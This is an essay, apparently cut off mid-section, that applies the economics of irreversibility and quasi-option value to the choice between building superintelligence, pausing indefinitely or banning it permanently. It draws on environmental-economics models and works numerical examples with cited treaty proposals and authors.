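# Irreversibility and option value in the choice to renounce superintelligence for good

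## The three courses and why the choice between them is hard

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, and people disagree about whether anyone should build one. Unlike most choices about technology, some of the choices here may be irreversible. Humanity might have no way of taking superintelligence back once it exists, and a prohibition might become so entrenched that no later generation could lift it. Economists have a theory of such choices, built around quasi-option value, the extra value of not committing yet that comes from being able to act on what one learns later. The theory seems to favour waiting in the case of superintelligence, but whether it does depends on concrete questions about machines, treaties and death rates.

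Building superintelligence and renouncing it both risk great losses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars. Renouncing it would therefore also mean the deaths of people it could have saved.

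### Three courses

Going ahead means developing superintelligence without waiting for further evidence that it is safe. A company that finishes one model, likes the results and starts training a larger one is going ahead, even if no one there would describe it that way.

A permanent ban is a prohibition intended never to be lifted and designed to resist repeal. An example would be a treaty that outlaws superintelligence, has no amendment procedure, and requires its members to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips.

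An indefinite pause also has no fixed end date, but its proponents intend to lift it if stated conditions hold. For example, the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, as the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* records. "Indefinite" here means only that nobody has set an end date, though in ordinary speech it can suggest "forever".

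An act is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier set of choices, or can do so only with prohibitive effort or expense. A town that sells a disused railway line for housing could in principle buy back every house and lay the track again, but no council would pay for it. Irreversibility concerns the choices that remain, not how bad the result is. A terrible accident from which people recover fully is therefore reversible in this sense, while a comfortable arrangement that nobody can leave is irreversible.

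### The same treaty can be a pause or a ban

An indefinite pause and a permanent ban can have exactly the same wording when they are signed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, prohibits training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a high-end AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Someone who wanted superintelligence never to exist could sign every one of these clauses, but Scher and colleagues want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely.

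A treaty's "unlimited duration" is weak evidence of what its parties intend. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight treaty regimes on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mostly deal with withdrawal by a single state. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both from 1972, were given unlimited duration. The United States withdrew from the first in 2002, while no party has ever withdrawn from the second.

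Part of the difference between a pause and a ban is purpose, since the duration clause can't account for it. If convincing proof of safety arrived the day after signing, governments that had wanted a pause would start discussing how to lift it, while those that had wanted a ban would see no reason to meet.

A pause also needs a lifting test, which sets the conditions for ending it. Finke separates relaxation conditions, under which the parties loosen the limits, from termination conditions, under which they end the agreement. He observes that an agreement with neither suits people who think certain kinds of AI should never exist. The conditions he quotes from Scher and colleagues include an established consensus that alignment methods work (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). A lifting test can be written into the treaty or a preamble, or left as an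 unwritten understanding among the negotiators, but an unwritten test may be lost when they retire.

Resistance to repeal depends less on a treaty's text than one might expect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke goes through article by article, the parties to any treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, whatever its wording. Drafters can make it harder for one state to leave alone. If a treaty has no exit provision, a party may generally withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But whether a ban lasts would depend mostly on political and industrial conditions. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. If he is right, a pause could become a permanent ban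 without any change to its text.

### Doing nothing means going ahead

With most irreversible acts, doing nothing keeps the choice open. An owner who leaves a forest standing this year can still fell it next year. Superintelligence is different because the work has already begun, so making no decision amounts to going ahead. Scher and colleagues note that many AI laboratories have the stated goal of building systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research describes a "light-touch" path, on which governments leave the main decisions to the companies, and judges it similar to the state of affairs in April 2026. Without a decision to stop them, the companies will carry on, and will reach superintelligence if their methods allow it.

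Somebody has to organise and fund a pause, even though it can sound like a cautious option that requires only restraint. MIRI calls the necessary equipment an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous projects and checking that they stay halted. Building it could take years. Inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and verify what their owners do with them. Scher and colleagues, who want all this, are fairly open about the drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They also concede that the regime would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more.

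One country also cannot pause alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The estimate is rough, and they are arguing for a global agreement, but it is close to the gap of around seven months that Finke gives between American and Chinese models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, are going ahead even though, Finke reports, both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

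The word "we" can mislead in this debate because it suggests a single decision-maker. Bostrom points out that his own models assume someone could choose the date of superintelligence, when in fact control over it is divided among parties who want different things. An argument that a single wise planner should pause is still worth having, but it leaves open whether actual governments and companies could carry out the plan.

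### Who wants what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the writers best known for demanding a ban, but what they call a ban is a very long, indefinite pause. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide prohibition on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they think research would eventually get round any prohibition. They would not want it to last forever even if it could, because humanity's descendants deserve to "become whatever they wish to be". They would use the pause to develop biotechnology that makes people intelligent enough to handle the transition to superintelligence.

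Bostrom comes closest to defending going ahead. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He tentatively advises moving quickly until the capability exists, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when tests on the real system would teach the most. But he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent. Other critics go further and oppose any indefinite pause. They argue that governments would keep extending it and that only a global police state could enforce it for more than a few decades.

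Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports restraint, particularly "building the brakes" so that people could slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger turned up. He thinks that deciding never to develop superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that this option will be available, because real efforts at restraint will have too many gaps to last forever. He accepts that people could begin a period of restraint without having settled whether superintelligence should ever exist, and use the time to become better at deciding. This is perhaps the purest case for keeping the choice open, but Carlsmith is wary of it. He warns that "slow down and get wiser" always sounds reasonable, and that it is easy to forget what might be lost by slowing down.

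Few people defend renouncing superintelligence for good, and Finke finds that most proposed limits on AI development are intended to end eventually. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for closing "the Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all tasks. Finke cites him for the view that certain levels of AI capability should never exist, though the metaphor is less final, since gates can reopen. As Carlsmith describes the proposal, people would give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and would build "tool AI" in the hope of getting many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects them to lose more of those benefits than Aguirre hopes, and sees both tool AI and a global pause as intermediate stages.

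The permanent ban belongs in the comparison even though few people support it. The realistic worry is that a pause could become permanent with hardly anyone having argued for that outcome.

### Whose interests count

Part of the disagreement is moral. On a person-affecting view, one judges an outcome by how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, one also counts the welfare of people who will exist only if we choose one way. If a delay of fifty years made extinction less likely, the people with most to gain would be the many generations who might never be born if humanity went extinct. But most of today's adults would die during the delay, and would lose whatever superintelligence might have done for them. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He notes there that in a 2003 paper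 he took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile in theory if they lowered the risk of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to leave future people out, and accepts longer delays partly for that reason. The two views disagree more about how long a pause is justified than about a permanent ban. If people could one day build superintelligence safely, and if it would do anything like what its supporters expect, then never building it is a great loss on either view.

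### The argument for the pause

The case for an indefinite pause does not require anyone to know whether superintelligence would be safe. It starts from the fact that nobody knows. It concludes that pausing now and choosing later is better than committing today either to building superintelligence or to renouncing it, and it needs five premises:

1. **Building superintelligence is irreversible.** If people could switch it off and return to where they had been, then trying it might be the quickest way to find out whether it is safe.
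2. **An entrenched ban is irreversible.** If a later generation could easily repeal it, a ban would keep the choice open about as well as a pause does.
3. **Waiting will teach us something that we would act on.** A discovery that would change nobody's decision adds nothing to the option value of waiting, however interesting it is.
4. **Waiting is affordable.** The background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or of civilisational catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, continues throughout a pause. What people learn has to be worth more than what they lose in the meantime.
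5. **A pause can keep both choices open.** It must not harden into a ban. It must also not lapse, which is to say end through cheating, withdrawal or cheaper technology before anyone has decided that its conditions hold.

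## Quasi-option value when only one act is irreversible

Economists first worked out the logic of this argument for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards and whose future value was unknown. Claude Henry published two papers on the same problem that year, including *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. In Arrow and Fisher's model, only development is irreversible. Applied to superintelligence, the model treats building as final and assumes that governments can lift a prohibition at any time and at no cost, which favours the pause.

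### Develop now, or wait and learn

The model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses d₁, which is 1 if she develops the land and 0 if she leaves it alone. If she leaves it alone, she chooses again in the second period, and d₂ records that choice in the same way. B₁(d₁) is the first-period benefit, which she knows. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the second-period benefit, which also depends on an unknown fact θ, such as whether some plant in the forest would cure a disease. The notation is Michael Hanemann's, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989) use it in *Option Value* to compare the two first-period choices with and without news about θ.

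If the planner develops now, news makes no difference, because she can't act on it:

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

E means the expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If she leaves the land alone but expects no news, or expects to ignore it, she may as well decide today what to do in the second period. She picks whichever act is better on average:

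V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If she will learn θ and use what she learns, she can decide later and pick the better act in each case:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two formulas differ only in the order of E and max, that is, in whether she chooses before or after she knows θ. Quasi-option value is the gap between them:

QOV = V̂(0) − V∗(0)

Quasi-option value is never negative, since a planner with news can always do what she would have done without it. In the model, the news is free and arrives whether or not she develops. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, single out the second assumption as very important.

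Fisher and Hanemann apply the formula to a wild relative of maize from the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant is perennial, so a crop bred from it would not need replanting every year. Some of the figures are hypothetical. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat brings any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it does. Expected benefits in the second period are then $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, yet quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. So the planner should develop now only if development beats preservation by more than $0.328 billion in the first period.

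### A worked example

Suppose that a good superintelligence is worth 100, a future without superintelligence 40 and a catastrophe 0, and that superintelligence has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well. These numbers are invented. The three values measure how good each outcome is overall, so they already include any extra weight given to avoiding catastrophe. Suppose also, for now, that benefits in the first period are zero.

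Building now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, and never building is worth 40. A planner who had to decide today would build. If she waits and learns for certain from research which outcome to expect, she builds in the good case and refrains in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76. If she waited but ignored the research, she would build anyway and expect 60. Quasi-option value is therefore 76 − 60 = 16. All of it comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which she learns that the outcome would be bad and gains 40 points by not building.

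Waiting also beats a permanent ban, which is worth 40. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that a planner who waits can still preserve the land for ever, so waiting is at least as good as committing to preservation today, and better if the news might favour development. Even if the chance of a good outcome were only 10 per cent, waiting for perfect news would be worth 46, compared with 40 for a permanent ban and 10 for building now. In this model nobody has a reason to renounce superintelligence for good before the news arrives, though this assumes that waiting loses nothing and a pause never becomes permanent.

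Real evidence would be less reliable. Suppose the planner has a safety test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether building would turn out well or badly. The result will be "safe" in 56 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and the chance of a good outcome is then 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86 per cent. After an "unsafe" result it is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 per cent. Building would then be worth about 27, so she refrains and gets 40. Waiting is worth 0.56 × 85.7 + 0.44 × 40 = 65.6, and quasi-option value falls to 5.6, about two-thirds less than with a perfect test.

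### When no news would change the decision

A test that is 65 per cent accurate is worth nothing. After an "unsafe" result, the chance of a good outcome would still be about 45 per cent, so building would be worth 45. That is more than 40, so the planner would build whatever the result. The break-even accuracy in this example is about 69 per cent. The third premise of the argument for the pause depends on the same point, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) makes about developing land.

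Whether a test is useful also depends on what the planner believed beforehand. The 80 per cent test can change a planner's decision only if they initially put the chance of a good outcome between about 14 and 73 per cent. Someone who starts at 85 per cent would build even after a bad result, and someone who starts at 5 per cent would refrain even after a good one. The test is worth nothing to either of them, even if they agree on how accurate it is. People who are close to undecided have the most to gain from waiting. With perfect news, quasi-option value peaks at 24, when the chance of a good outcome is 40 per cent and building is as attractive as never building.

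This fits the actual debate rather awkwardly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a very long pause, but they are so sure that building now would end in disaster that a moderately good test would be worth nothing to them. For waiting to have value in their case, it would have to bring much stronger evidence or a different kind of benefit. The model treats θ as a fact that research uncovers, whereas alignment research is also meant to make a good outcome more likely. If a pause raised the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 70 per cent and taught nobody anything, waiting would be worth 70. The extra 10 would be an ordinary return on research rather than quasi-option value, but it would still be a good reason to wait.

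The value of news also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the good outcome were worth 80 and the bad one 30, building would still be worth 60 on average, but perfect news would add only 4, because a planner who built in the bad case would lose just 10 points. If the bad outcome were worth 45, better than never building, news would add nothing. Graham-Tomasi proves more generally that greater initial uncertainty about the land's value raises the cost of developing it early.

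### Similar names for different things

Economists have used "option value" for at least three quantities, only one of which is the 16 in the example. The oldest comes from Burton Weisbrod, who argued in 1964 that preserving a place has a value beyond what visitors gain from using it. Later writers identified this with a premium for risk aversion, defined as the most a cautious person would pay to keep the option of visiting a park at a set price, minus the benefit they expect on average from visiting. Fisher and Krutilla note that this premium can be negative, because leaving a river undammed also has risks, such as floods and power failures. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a planner who cares only about averages still gains 16 by waiting.

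It also differs from the value of information, though the two are easy to confuse. The value of information compares the best plan with news and the best plan without it, and lets the planner make a different first move in each. Quasi-option value assumes that she waits in both. The difference shows up once building brings some benefit in the first period, or, put the other way round, once waiting has a cost:

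| First-period gain from building | Build now | Wait for perfect news | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 76 | 16 | 16 | Wait |
| 5 | 65 | 76 | 16 | 11 | Wait |
| 20 | 80 | 76 | 16 | 0 | Build |

When the gain is 20, the planner builds at once, so the news is worth nothing to her. Quasi-option value is still 16, because it measures what the news would be worth if she waited. Hanemann (1989) established the distinction in *Information and the concept of option value*, and Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that anyone should wait. In this example, building now is right if it brings a gain of more than 16 that waiting would forgo.

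Robert Pindyck observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that firms can't recover most of what they invest but can usually delay investing it. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a firm that could build a widget factory today or wait a year to see whether the price of widgets goes up or down. The value of the option to postpone is the difference between what the firm's best plan is worth when it may postpone and what its best plan is worth when it must invest now or never.

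Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that this is formally the same as quasi-option value. But his proof cancels the first-period terms, which works only if waiting is the best first move both with and without news. When building brings a first-period gain of 5, the option to postpone is worth 76 − 65 = 11, while quasi-option value remains 16. A 2014 paper by Christian Traeger, cited in the OECD chapter, distinguishes the two more carefully. In that paper, quasi-option value is the value of learning if one postpones, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of postponing when one will learn. The net value is more useful for a decision about a pause.

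Quasi-option value is also not an extra benefit to add to the others. Fisher and Krutilla interpret it as a subsidy. A payment of 16 for waiting would lead a planner who ignores the prospect of news to the right choice. But Mäler (2002) points out in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that the same payment would mislead a planner who had already taken the news into account. With a first-period gain of 20, she would correctly prefer acting, worth 80, to waiting, worth 76, but the subsidy would raise the apparent value of waiting to 92. Advocates of a pause make this mistake if they count the benefit of a better-informed decision and then add something for "keeping our options open".

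### Why the irreversibility effect is not a law

In the model so far, the prospect of learning can only make the planner more reluctant to develop. Henry named this the irreversibility effect. The proof covers only a planner who must develop all of the land or none of it, and who can never reverse development. Fisher and Krutilla report Hanemann's finding that the effect does not hold in general when the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

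In 1980 Larry Epstein gave a condition under which the effect does hold, and both Mäler and Graham-Tomasi build on it. Let x₁ be how far the planner goes in the first period and x₂ how far she has gone by the second. Let ξ be her beliefs, which give each possible state of the world zᵢ a probability ξᵢ. The best that she can still expect, after going as far as x₁ and coming to hold beliefs ξ, is

J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

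where U is her payoff and Σ adds up over the states. The derivative ∂J/∂x₁ is the effect of going slightly further in the first period. Provided that J is itself concave in x₁, Epstein's condition is as follows:

- If ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in ξ, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in ξ, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.

If it is neither, the prospect of learning may shift the planner's choice in either direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the effect.

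The reason is that a better test spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. Before the 80 per cent test, she puts the chance of a good outcome at 60 per cent. Afterwards she will put it at either 86 or 27 per cent, and these average 60 when weighted by their probabilities. Spreading a concave function's inputs around the same average lowers its average value. So if the payoff from going further now is concave in beliefs, a better test makes going further less attractive.

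The superintelligence example meets the condition. Suppose x₁ is the share of the project that the planner builds now, with payoffs in proportion, and let p be the chance of a good outcome. Then ∂J/∂x₁ = min{0, 100p − 40}. If p is above 40 per cent, she will want to build everything in the second period anyway, so starting early does no harm. If p is below 40 per cent, she will wish she had not started, and she loses 40 − 100p. The function is concave because it rises with p up to 40 per cent and is flat after that. At p = 60 per cent it is 0. Perfect news moves p to 100 per cent or to 0, and the average value of ∂J/∂x₁ becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−40) = −16, which is the quasi-option value with its sign reversed.

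Mäler shows how the effect can fail if the planner can restore the land at a constant cost per unit. Suppose people could shut down a superintelligence, at a cost of 15, and return to the world without it, which is worth 40. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome is 20 per cent and that building brings 14 in the first period.

If a planner who expects no news were to build, she would collect the 14 and then shut the system down, for a total of 14 + 40 − 15 = 39. Never building is worth 40, so she refrains. If she expects perfect news, waiting is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. Building now is worth 14 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 54, because she keeps a good system and shuts down a bad one. The prospect of learning therefore leads her to build, because the chance that she will shut the system down and lose the 15 falls from certainty to 0.8.

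In Epstein's terms, the shutdown option keeps ∂J/∂x₁ from falling below −15. The function is now flat up to p = 25 per cent, rises until 40 per cent and is then flat again, so it is neither concave nor convex. At a starting chance of 60 per cent the effect returns, even though the loss from a shutdown is the same. Mäler suggests that such a result may explain why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty over climate damage is a reason to cut emissions more or less.

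The planner may not know whether building is reversible. In the base example, if there is an even chance that the planner could undo a bad superintelligence for free once the news came, building now is worth 68, midway between 60 and 76, and the advantage of waiting shrinks from 16 to 8. Mäler proves that the best amount of early development falls as the probability of irreversibility rises, so a serious chance that building is final is enough to give the planner some reason for caution.

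*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it also fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they strongly dislike trading consumption in one period for consumption in another.

The assumption that learning doesn't depend on building matters more here. Graham-Tomasi contrasts felling more trees, which is unlikely to reveal what a wilderness is worth, with exploratory drilling for oil, which does reveal whether more drilling would pay. Suppose building were the only way to learn whether superintelligence is safe. A planner who waited would learn nothing and still expect 60. One who built a tenth of the project would learn the truth and expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 40) = 74.4, even though she could never undo that tenth.

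That sum rests on the assumption that a tenth of the project does a tenth of the damage, which may be badly wrong for superintelligence. Fisher and Krutilla raise the same difficulty about carbon dioxide, since nobody can partition the atmosphere and experiment on one part of it. They add that people learn little from experiments when the harm appears late. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, escape from refrigerators only after people scrap the appliances, and the skin cancers that result from ozone damage appear later still.

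The argument also assumes that the decision to preserve can be reversed. Fisher and Krutilla treat protecting Yellowstone's geysers as reversible because a legislature can repeal its own laws, whereas no engineer could bring back Old Faithful. Graham-Tomasi suggested that governments might find it politically impossible to withdraw protection from a wilderness, in which case preserving it would also be irreversible.

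## When building and banning are both irreversible

A planner who can't undo a decision to cut down a forest or a decision to protect it has reason to be wary of both. Climate economists met a similar problem in the 1990s. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how much harm they will do. But there is also a reason to wait, because companies that install cleaner equipment can't get their money back if the harm turns out to be slight.

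### Sunk costs and lasting damage

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which the two reasons nearly cancel out. A government can spend $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant for good. Emissions run at 300,000 tons a year, each ton does $20 of damage a year while it remains in the environment, and 2 per cent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. After ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting at once, because the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of damage.

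But the government could also wait ten years and then decide. Compared with waiting, the cost of acting now is

K(1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

where K is the $2 billion, r is a discount rate of 4 per cent and T is the ten years. A government that waits keeps its money for now and has only an even chance of spending it later. The benefit of acting now is $1.243 billion. Of this, $0.824 billion is damage from ten more years of pollution. The other $0.419 billion is damage from later pollution in the case where the harm turns out to be low and the government never acts. So waiting is better, by $87 million.

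Small changes to the figures reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year, so that the damage is harder to undo, the benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion and the government shouldn't wait. If the damage might turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, the average is unchanged but waiting is worth $506 million more than acting now. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". With the average held fixed, only the good case affects the value of waiting, because the government would regret having spent the money in that case, whereas in the bad case it would adopt the policy anyway.

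Other economists have reached similarly conditional results. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less today, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if pollution control has no sunk costs. If it does have sunk costs, faster learning can call for either lower or higher initial emissions. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a planner who may be unable to scale an investment down should invest less, and one who may be unable to scale it up should invest more. A planner who may be unable to do either could have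 reasons to invest less and reasons to invest more.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither half of Epstein's condition, so we can't use that condition to tell whether the prospect of better information favours deeper emissions cuts now. They derive a different condition under which that prospect does favour deeper cuts.

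Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that in much of this literature sunk costs favour delay more strongly than irreversible damage favours early action. Pindyck's 1998 model illustrates the size of the sunk-cost effect. A government that knows the damage per ton will stay constant should act once the damage reaches $16 a year. If the damage fluctuates by 20 per cent a year, the threshold doubles to $32, and at 40 per cent it is about $60. Saphores and Carr reach the opposite conclusion for uncertainty about the environment itself. In their model, a government that is uncertain enough should curb emissions immediately.

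### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pindyck's result depends on pollution being gradual, so it doesn't show that governments should be slow to restrict AI. As Pindyck explains, adopting a policy changes the whole future path of emissions, while doing nothing for a short time adds only that period's emissions to the stock. A year of going ahead with AI may also do little harm, but one such year could bring a superintelligence that nobody can withdraw, and nobody would know beforehand which year.

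Pollution with a tipping point is a closer match. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, study the Asian carp, which have spread north from the Mississippi. The conventional view is that nobody could eradicate them from the Great Lakes once they were established there. In the paper's model, the damage becomes irreversible at one threshold, and acting against it becomes worth the sunk costs at another. Governments can avoid the irreversible damage if the economic threshold comes first, but if it comes second, the damage is inevitable even when everyone acts optimally by the model's standards. With AI, the second order would mean that systems passed the point of no return before the evidence of danger was strong enough for governments to accept the cost of stopping. This is hard to rule out because nobody knows where either threshold lies.

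The other difference is more favourable to waiting. In each period, Pindyck's government can either pay for the policy or go on polluting. It can't stop the pollution without sinking the $2 billion. An indefinite pause would stop the building of superintelligence without renouncing it. A pause does have sunk costs, such as the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, but a permanent ban also gives up everything that a safe superintelligence could have provided. Pindyck reports that Kolstad found temporary emissions cuts to be better than permanent ones in a 1994 model with learning, which offers some support for treating temporary restraint differently.

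Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give a definition of the irreversibility effect that suits a choice with a middle course. Let x̂₁ be the first-period choice that leaves the planner with the most flexibility. Let x₁* be her best choice when she expects better information, and x₁** her best choice when she expects worse. The effect holds if

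|x₁* − x̂₁| ≤ |x₁** − x̂₁|

The prospect of better information never moves the decision-maker further from the flexible choice. In Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example, the flexible choice is to develop nothing, which is at one end of the scale. If building superintelligence is at one end and banning it for good is at the other, the flexible choice is a pause somewhere in between, and the prospect of better information can count against both extremes.

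This assumes that governments can adjust a pause. Pindyck doubts this for environmental policy, which he thinks is politically difficult both to adopt and to change. In a talk on the work in his 2016 paper, Sims lists both "political inflexibility" and sunk costs as sources of irreversibility.

### Three courses in one example

As in the base example, a good superintelligence is worth 100, a future without superintelligence 40 and a catastrophe 0, and p is the chance that building would turn out well. These numbers are illustrative. The only change is that the ban is permanent, so a planner who bans superintelligence now gets 40 whatever she learns later, because she can't lift the ban.

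Building is then worth 100p and the ban is worth 40. A pause that costs nothing, never fails and always ends in perfect news is worth 100p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 60p. Quasi-option value is the value of the pause minus the better of the two commitments:

QOV = 40 + 60p − max{100p, 40} = min{60p, 40(1 − p)}

In the second form, quasi-option value is the smaller of the two average losses that pausing avoids. A planner who bans superintelligence loses 60 if it would have gone well, an average loss of 60p. One who builds it loses 40 if it goes badly, an average loss of 40(1 − p).

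At a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, quasi-option value is 16, as before, because building is still the better commitment. Below 40 per cent, it changes. When governments could lift a ban freely, a planner who put the chance at 30 per cent lost nothing by banning superintelligence. Now the pause is worth 58 and the ban is worth 40, so she loses 18 by committing to the ban. Quasi-option value still peaks at 24, when the chance is 40 per cent, and it is zero at 0 and 100 per cent.

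This pause beats both commitments at every other probability. That is little reassurance, because it follows directly from the assumption that the pause is free and reliable.

### Partly reversible steps

Most real acts lie somewhere between reversible and irreversible. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, study a firm that buys machines today and may later sell some of them at a loss or buy more at a higher price. Each purchase gives the firm a put option, which is the right to sell the machine later at a known price. It also uses up a call option, which is the right to buy that machine later instead. The firm should keep buying until

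N(K₁) = b − γP′(K₁) + γC′(K₁)

K₁ is the number of machines the firm buys now, b is the price of one, and γ discounts later amounts to the present. N is what the last machine would earn if the firm never bought or sold again, P′ is the value of the put option on that machine, and C′ is the value of the call option. The put option makes buying now more attractive, and the call option makes it less attractive.

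Irreversibility removes the put option, but Abel and colleagues show that this alone is no reason to hold back. The firm gains from waiting only because it can still buy machines later. If it couldn't, the call option would be worthless too, and the firm should buy whenever N is at least b.

At a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, building superintelligence now is worth 20 more than never building it. But a planner who builds now gives up the option to wait and build only if she learns that it will go well. That option is worth 36, a 60 per cent chance of gaining 60, and the difference of 16 is the quasi-option value. If a pause might become permanent, she can't count on keeping the option. Once the chance of a permanent pause reaches about 44 per cent, the option is worth only 20 and she may as well build at once. If she is sure that a pause would never end, the irreversibility of building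 gives her no reason to pause, because she is choosing between building and a permanent ban.

A ban that governments could repeal at a loss comes with a put option. If repeal reduced the payoff by 15, a planner who banned superintelligence would repeal the ban after good news and keep it after bad news. With a 60 per cent chance of good news, the ban would be worth 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 40 = 67, which is better than building. If repeal reduced the payoff by more than 60, she would never use the option and the ban would be worth 40 again.

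Pindyck finds a similar cut-off in his pollution example. A government that can recover less than 62.5 per cent of what it spent would never reverse the policy, so the option to reverse it is worthless. If it can recover 90 per cent, acting now becomes the better choice, because the cost falls from $1.330 billion to $0.726 billion while the benefit falls only from $1.243 billion to $0.824 billion. By the same reasoning, people worried about superintelligence could accept a prohibition more readily if they trusted the procedure for lifting it.

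Abel and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty has an ambiguous effect on investment, since it raises the value of both options. Under their "Goldilocks principle", only middling news affects how much the firm should invest today. If the news is very bad, the firm sells machines at the known price, so even worse news wouldn't increase its loss on those machines. A planner who has built a superintelligence that nobody can shut down has no such limit on her losses, so she has to care about exactly how bad the bad case is.

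### A pause that can fail

A real pause might fail in several ways. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, which is worth 40 like any other ban, and another 20 per cent chance of lapsing into a hurried build that is a third less likely to succeed than a build today. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, happens first and leaves nothing of value. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, the planner gets perfect news and acts on it. These probabilities are illustrative too.

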